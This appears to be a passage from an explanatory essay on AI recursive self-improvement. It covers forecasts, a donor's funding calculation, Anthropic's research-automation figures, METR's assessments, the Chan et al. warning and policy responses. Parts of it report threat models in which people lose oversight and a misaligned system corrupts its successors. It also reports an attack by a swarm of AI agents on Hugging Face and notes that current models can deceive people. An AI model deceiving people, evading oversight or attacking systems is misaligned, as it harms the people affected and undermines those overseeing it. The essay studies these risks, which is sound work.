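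They keep much of their earlier view, still expecting human and organisational change to set the pace and calling resilience the most neglected defence. But they now treat obstacles as problems to work on. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they would ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. The first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay had barely mentioned.

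They doubt that existing tests measure it well, because most use tasks whose answers a program can check. In their own first trials, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote it up, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is useful evidence against fully automated research, at least with those agents, but weaker evidence against acceleration, since AI can make human researchers much faster long before it can write a good paper alone. The most capable systems may also be inside companies, where outsiders can't test them.

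| Plan | What comes first | When it would work badly |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | Rules, agreements and tools that people must have before an explosion | If alignment fails, or AI progress stays slow for decades |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | A pause, then an American–Chinese agreement to delay superintelligence | If countries can cheat undetected, or the danger is small |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Defences in hospitals, power grids, biology and public institutions | If AI escapes control before the defences exist |
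| Kapoor and colleagues (2026) | The same defences, institutional reform and tests of self-improvement | If the decisive progress happens out of outsiders' sight |

### Choosing between two projects

Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. Project A is a procedure for halting a self-improving system, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if an intelligence explosion occurs and does nothing otherwise. Project B is better screening of DNA orders, which lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points either way. (The figures are invented.) If p is the probability of an explosion, A lowers the risk by p × 1 percentage point on average, so it is better than B when p is above 20 per cent.

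This partly answers the complaint that nobody can calculate such probabilities, because the donor only has to judge whether p is above or below 20 per cent. A donor who puts p at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 1 per cent should both choose B. But informed people's estimates of p fall on both sides of 20 per cent.

It also shows when research into p is worth paying for. Suppose a study could reveal in time whether an explosion is coming. At a p of 20 per cent, the donor would choose A in one case out of five and B in the other four, for an average of 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 points, compared with 0.2 without the study. At a p of 2 per cent, the study would add only 0.016 points, because the donor would nearly always choose B anyway. Real measurements would be slower and less certain, so these gains are upper limits.

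**Neglect.** If other donors have already funded the best ideas of type A, so that the next project removes only half a point, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If they have instead funded the best ideas of type B, so that the next project removes only 0.1 points, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Both sides say that their own field is the neglected one, but neither claim shows what the next project would achieve. Kapoor and colleagues make this claim about resilience, while the AI Futures Project estimated that papers on matters such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

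Diminishing returns also favour splitting the money. If each project's benefit grows with the square root of its budget, the best ratio of spending on A to spending on B is (p/0.2)². The donor should then divide the money equally when p is 20 per cent, still give A a fifth when p is 10 per cent, and still give B a fifth when p is 40 per cent.

**Deadlines.** If A has only an even chance of being ready before the explosion starts, its value halves and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. But deadlines can also make A more urgent. Suppose the donor can afford both projects, one this year and one next year. Starting A a year late makes it useless in half of the cases where an explosion occurs, a loss of 0.5p. Starting B a year late loses a tenth of its benefit, or 0.02 points. The donor should therefore start with A whenever p is above 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's test is also based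 on what people lose by waiting.

**Side effects.** To account for Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about restrictive policies, the calculation needs another term. If A adds 0.2 points of risk when no explosion comes, perhaps by concentrating power, it is better only when p − 0.2(1 − p) is more than 0.2, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. A written emergency procedure probably adds little risk of this kind, but a ban on open models might add a lot.

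Errors in the calculation can be correlated, because one mistake can affect several numbers. If A removes 1 point in a slow explosion but only 0.2 points in a fast one, and the two are equally likely, its average benefit is 0.6 points and the threshold is again 33 per cent. A donor who tests the procedure only against slow scenarios will overestimate its benefit.

Forecasts can share errors too. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027, but many relied on METR's study or Anthropic's own figures. Suppose a donor puts the probability of an explosion at 20 per cent, then sees one piece of evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33 per cent. If five methods repeat that evidence and the donor counts each as independent, the donor's estimate rises to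 89 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem in reverse. They wrote in 2025 that if their view was wrong, it was more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A donor who followed them in every choice could see every project fail for the same reason. Funding some work based on a different view of AI would slightly lower the average benefit by that donor's own estimates, but it would leave the donor with some projects that could still succeed if those estimates were wrong.

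## 2026: Automation inside the laboratories and the responses

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic. During 2026, the company published figures on how much of its research its AI systems were doing, then let outside evaluators examine its internal data. By December it had also slowed its work slightly. One of the two reasons its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI development.

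### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), these figures cover tasks that Anthropic's model, Claude, can mostly complete from a general instruction.

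Approved code is easy to count but is a poor measure of research. AI's share of the code rises if AI writes longer programs, or if researchers ask for programs they would once have done without. Even a real saving of time can have a modest effect. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI does 80 per cent of it. The researcher saves 32 per cent of the working week and works about 1.5 times as fast, or less if somebody has to check the code. If AI wrote all of the code, the researcher would still work only about 1.7 times as fast.

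The 26 per cent figure is more useful because it covers research tasks as well as programming. If those tasks no longer took any human time, and were typical of the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

Both figures measure how much AI contributes to research. Whether that contribution makes progress accelerate also depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, a company could automate all its research and each improvement would still take longer than the last. The automated share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it would stop rising just when an intelligence explosion might be starting.

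Other evidence about AI's research ability is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and an automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review at a machine learning workshop. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### METR's time horizons

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks at which it succeeds half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would reach a working month in less than ten months and three working months by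 early 2028. Chan and colleagues had made a similar extrapolation, which they called tentative, to months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

A steady doubling time means exponential growth, which companies can produce by putting in more chips and money each year. If AI progress were speeding up further progress, the doubling time should shorten, and it has. According to Chan and colleagues, horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but have doubled about every three since 2024. However, that change began too early for automated research to be the main cause, since AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025.

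New training methods are a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted these subjects, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said he was not surprised. Choosing which experiment to run next takes similar judgement, so if people still have to do it, AI could run ten times as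 many experiments without making research ten times as fast.

### Whether Anthropic is speeding up

METR's study of Anthropic, which prompted the new forecasts, tried to connect the inputs to research, which automation shares describe, with the outputs, which time horizons describe. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

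The estimate that progress had almost doubled comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

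It is even less certain how much of the acceleration AI caused. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for its guess of about 80 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking a figure that has already changed forecasts.

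Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August report in which the company told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

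METR estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even if that is right, any good tool can produce a one-off gain of that kind. The evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if the figure rose to 2 and then 3 as each model helped build a better one, without a matching rise in staff or chips. A single estimate can't show such a trend. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so a further rise is plausible.

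### The September warning

More than 20 researchers signed the paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel that in 2009 dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, also signed. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.

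They argue that an explosion would increase risk in three ways:

- AI capabilities could outpace society's ability to respond. Models that can help design biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards, for example, and governments would have less time to agree to slow or avoid a dangerous technology.
- People could lose oversight and control. As they did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the development of its successors.
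- Checks on power could fail, because they work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Automating government work would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. Between countries, fear of a rival's sudden lead could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

People can lose oversight of AI research even if it doesn't accelerate. If AI did nearly all the research at today's pace, people would still become less familiar with how each new system works. So even those who expect diminishing returns to prevent an intelligence explosion have a reason to watch how companies automate research.

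Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments. The most immediate is finding out what is happening inside the companies. They suggest standard reports on the pace of progress, how much of the research AI does, who oversees it and what goes wrong. Companies would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help researchers estimate r. Current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Governments could also place independent evaluators inside companies, as they already place inspectors at nuclear plants.

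A further priority is the ability to steer or slow an intelligence explosion. Governments could limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, require companies to isolate some automated research from the internet, or prepare to pause particular jobs in a data centre. The researchers warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except the one it favours. They also want countries to share information about incidents, develop ways to verify agreements and rehearse a crisis in war games.

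They also want society to prepare to adapt. Preparations would include emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and rules to stop governments from using AI unlawfully. Citizens and civil society groups would need access to capable AI too, so they could detect and challenge abuses.

The researchers acknowledge a lot of uncertainty. They say productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it, and that frictions such as scarce computing power might still prevent one. Even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The spread of capable systems could also help preserve the balance of power.

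They also admit that an intelligence explosion is hard to define exactly. That is a problem for any law that takes effect when one begins. Legislators can avoid it by choosing a more specific trigger, such as a measured fivefold rise in the pace of progress, but companies would then have a reason to dispute the measurement.

### Critics who think the threshold is distant

In October, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman published his objections in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, can improve algorithms used to train the language model behind it. But he thinks such systems come nowhere near showing that general intelligence can accelerate without human help.

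Klainerman compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years of research, chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what training objective could have led a machine to invent calculus or the theory of relativity. Current systems improve at goals people give them, while the greatest advances in science changed how people thought about the problem. He made this argument a month after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He does not deny that AI can find important proofs, but he expects major advances in AI to keep depending on human ideas for the foreseeable future.

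The comparison with chemistry is a good argument against treating the automation of many separate tasks as proof that a complete loop is close, but it is less convincing against a shorter explosion that still involves people. Chemists want the cell to work on its own, whereas an AI company's staff can supply whatever the machines lack. If a few good human ideas were enough to keep millions of AI researchers usefully busy, progress could still speed up dramatically.

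John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that models have for years helped write the code for their successors. He said attempts to have AI improve other AI systems had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, replied that companies were now much closer to such leaps. He said fully autonomous self-improvement was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

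However, in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a weak loop can run for years and still set off an explosion later. Thickstun's history of small gains is therefore limited evidence about what would happen near full automation.

### Amodei's decision to slow down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Safety incidents across the industry also alarmed him, especially an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

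The attack had done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. Without the expected growth in capability, the incident would still have justified better security and testing, but his case for slowing the whole industry would have been much weaker.

He said he had not thought a pause made sense in 2023 because studying the models of that time to learn how to control today's would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers have something relevant to study. He thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes a similar argument for pausing late, once researchers can examine the dangerous system itself.

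At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's plans and proposed principles for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

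Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. And it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The prospect of an intelligence explosion best explains the 14-day wait. Amodei calls it a first small step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help or understanding. There would be little reason for such a rule if AI contributed little to research. The pause in releases mainly addresses people misusing AI, which would be dangerous even if progress stopped today.

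The six-week training delay falls in between. A thief could misuse a stolen model however fast AI progresses, and poor alignment is dangerous even in a model that can't do research. But both risks become more urgent if the next model will help build the one after it. No incident prompted the delay, which suggests that Anthropic was acting mostly on what it expected.

### How much time the delays buy

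The AI Futures Project modelled the effects of both delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company should have better methods to use in the training run by January.

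The 14-day wait would make more difference if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei also suggested that the law might start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every leading company. The group's median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
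| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait before using each new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take 9.3 days with the new one, so each wait sets them back 4.7 days, or 28 days over six generations of models. The delay grows with the speedup, from almost nothing if a new model barely speeds up research to nearly 14 days if it speeds up research enormously. The rule is therefore most restrictive when AI is contributing most to its own improvement.

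A waiting period also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. But the limit works only if it covers all important improvements. Anthropic's promise applies to models that advance the frontier, and a company might make many smaller changes that never count as a new model. The AI Futures Project's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

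In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has offered to slow to 85. Even on the most generous calculation, six 14-day waits total only 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

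These decisions could also improve safety in ways that days of delay don't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if the next breakthrough arrives on the same date. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could both slow progress and speed up safety work.

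The deeper disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks that developers can keep the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He worries that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he doesn't want to lose the benefits of AI. Lifland thinks the world needs many more years to learn how to align superintelligence, which is longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by talks on an international agreement. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

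In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also questions Amodei's strategy of leading the industry so that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. A leading company sets an example, but it also gives its rivals a reason to move faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

### OpenAI and governments

After the attack on Hugging Face had already done harm, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Stan reports. This was its clearest act of restraint, but the company has not given up on automating research. In September it announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. By then, leaders of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

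The American government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a set of commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

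Despite its name, the accord is only weak evidence that the government was planning for an intelligence explosion. Audits and internal controls are useful for any powerful technology, and a government that expected years of progress within months would have more reason to limit the pace of development. But Amodei says the accord also advocated something similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could provide some of the information that Chan and colleagues want most, if companies let them share it.

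Amodei also welcomed a hotline that the United States had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resembles the information sharing that Chan and colleagues recommend, and it would be useful for accidents involving either self-improving AI or ordinary systems. It is much easier to agree on than a shared limit on the speed of AI development, because neither country has to give up any progress.

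Amodei's proposed law goes much further than the accord. It would require companies to undergo outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, observe the waiting period, and assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. The government could also block any training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet measure such risks well, but he supports that power because the alternative is to let companies judge themselves.

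It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. So far, individual states have led on regulation, and politicians have argued over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and both want AI companies to remain legally liable when their carelessness causes harm. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents victims can sue over, but it would be much less useful after a catastrophe that left no courts or no company able to pay.
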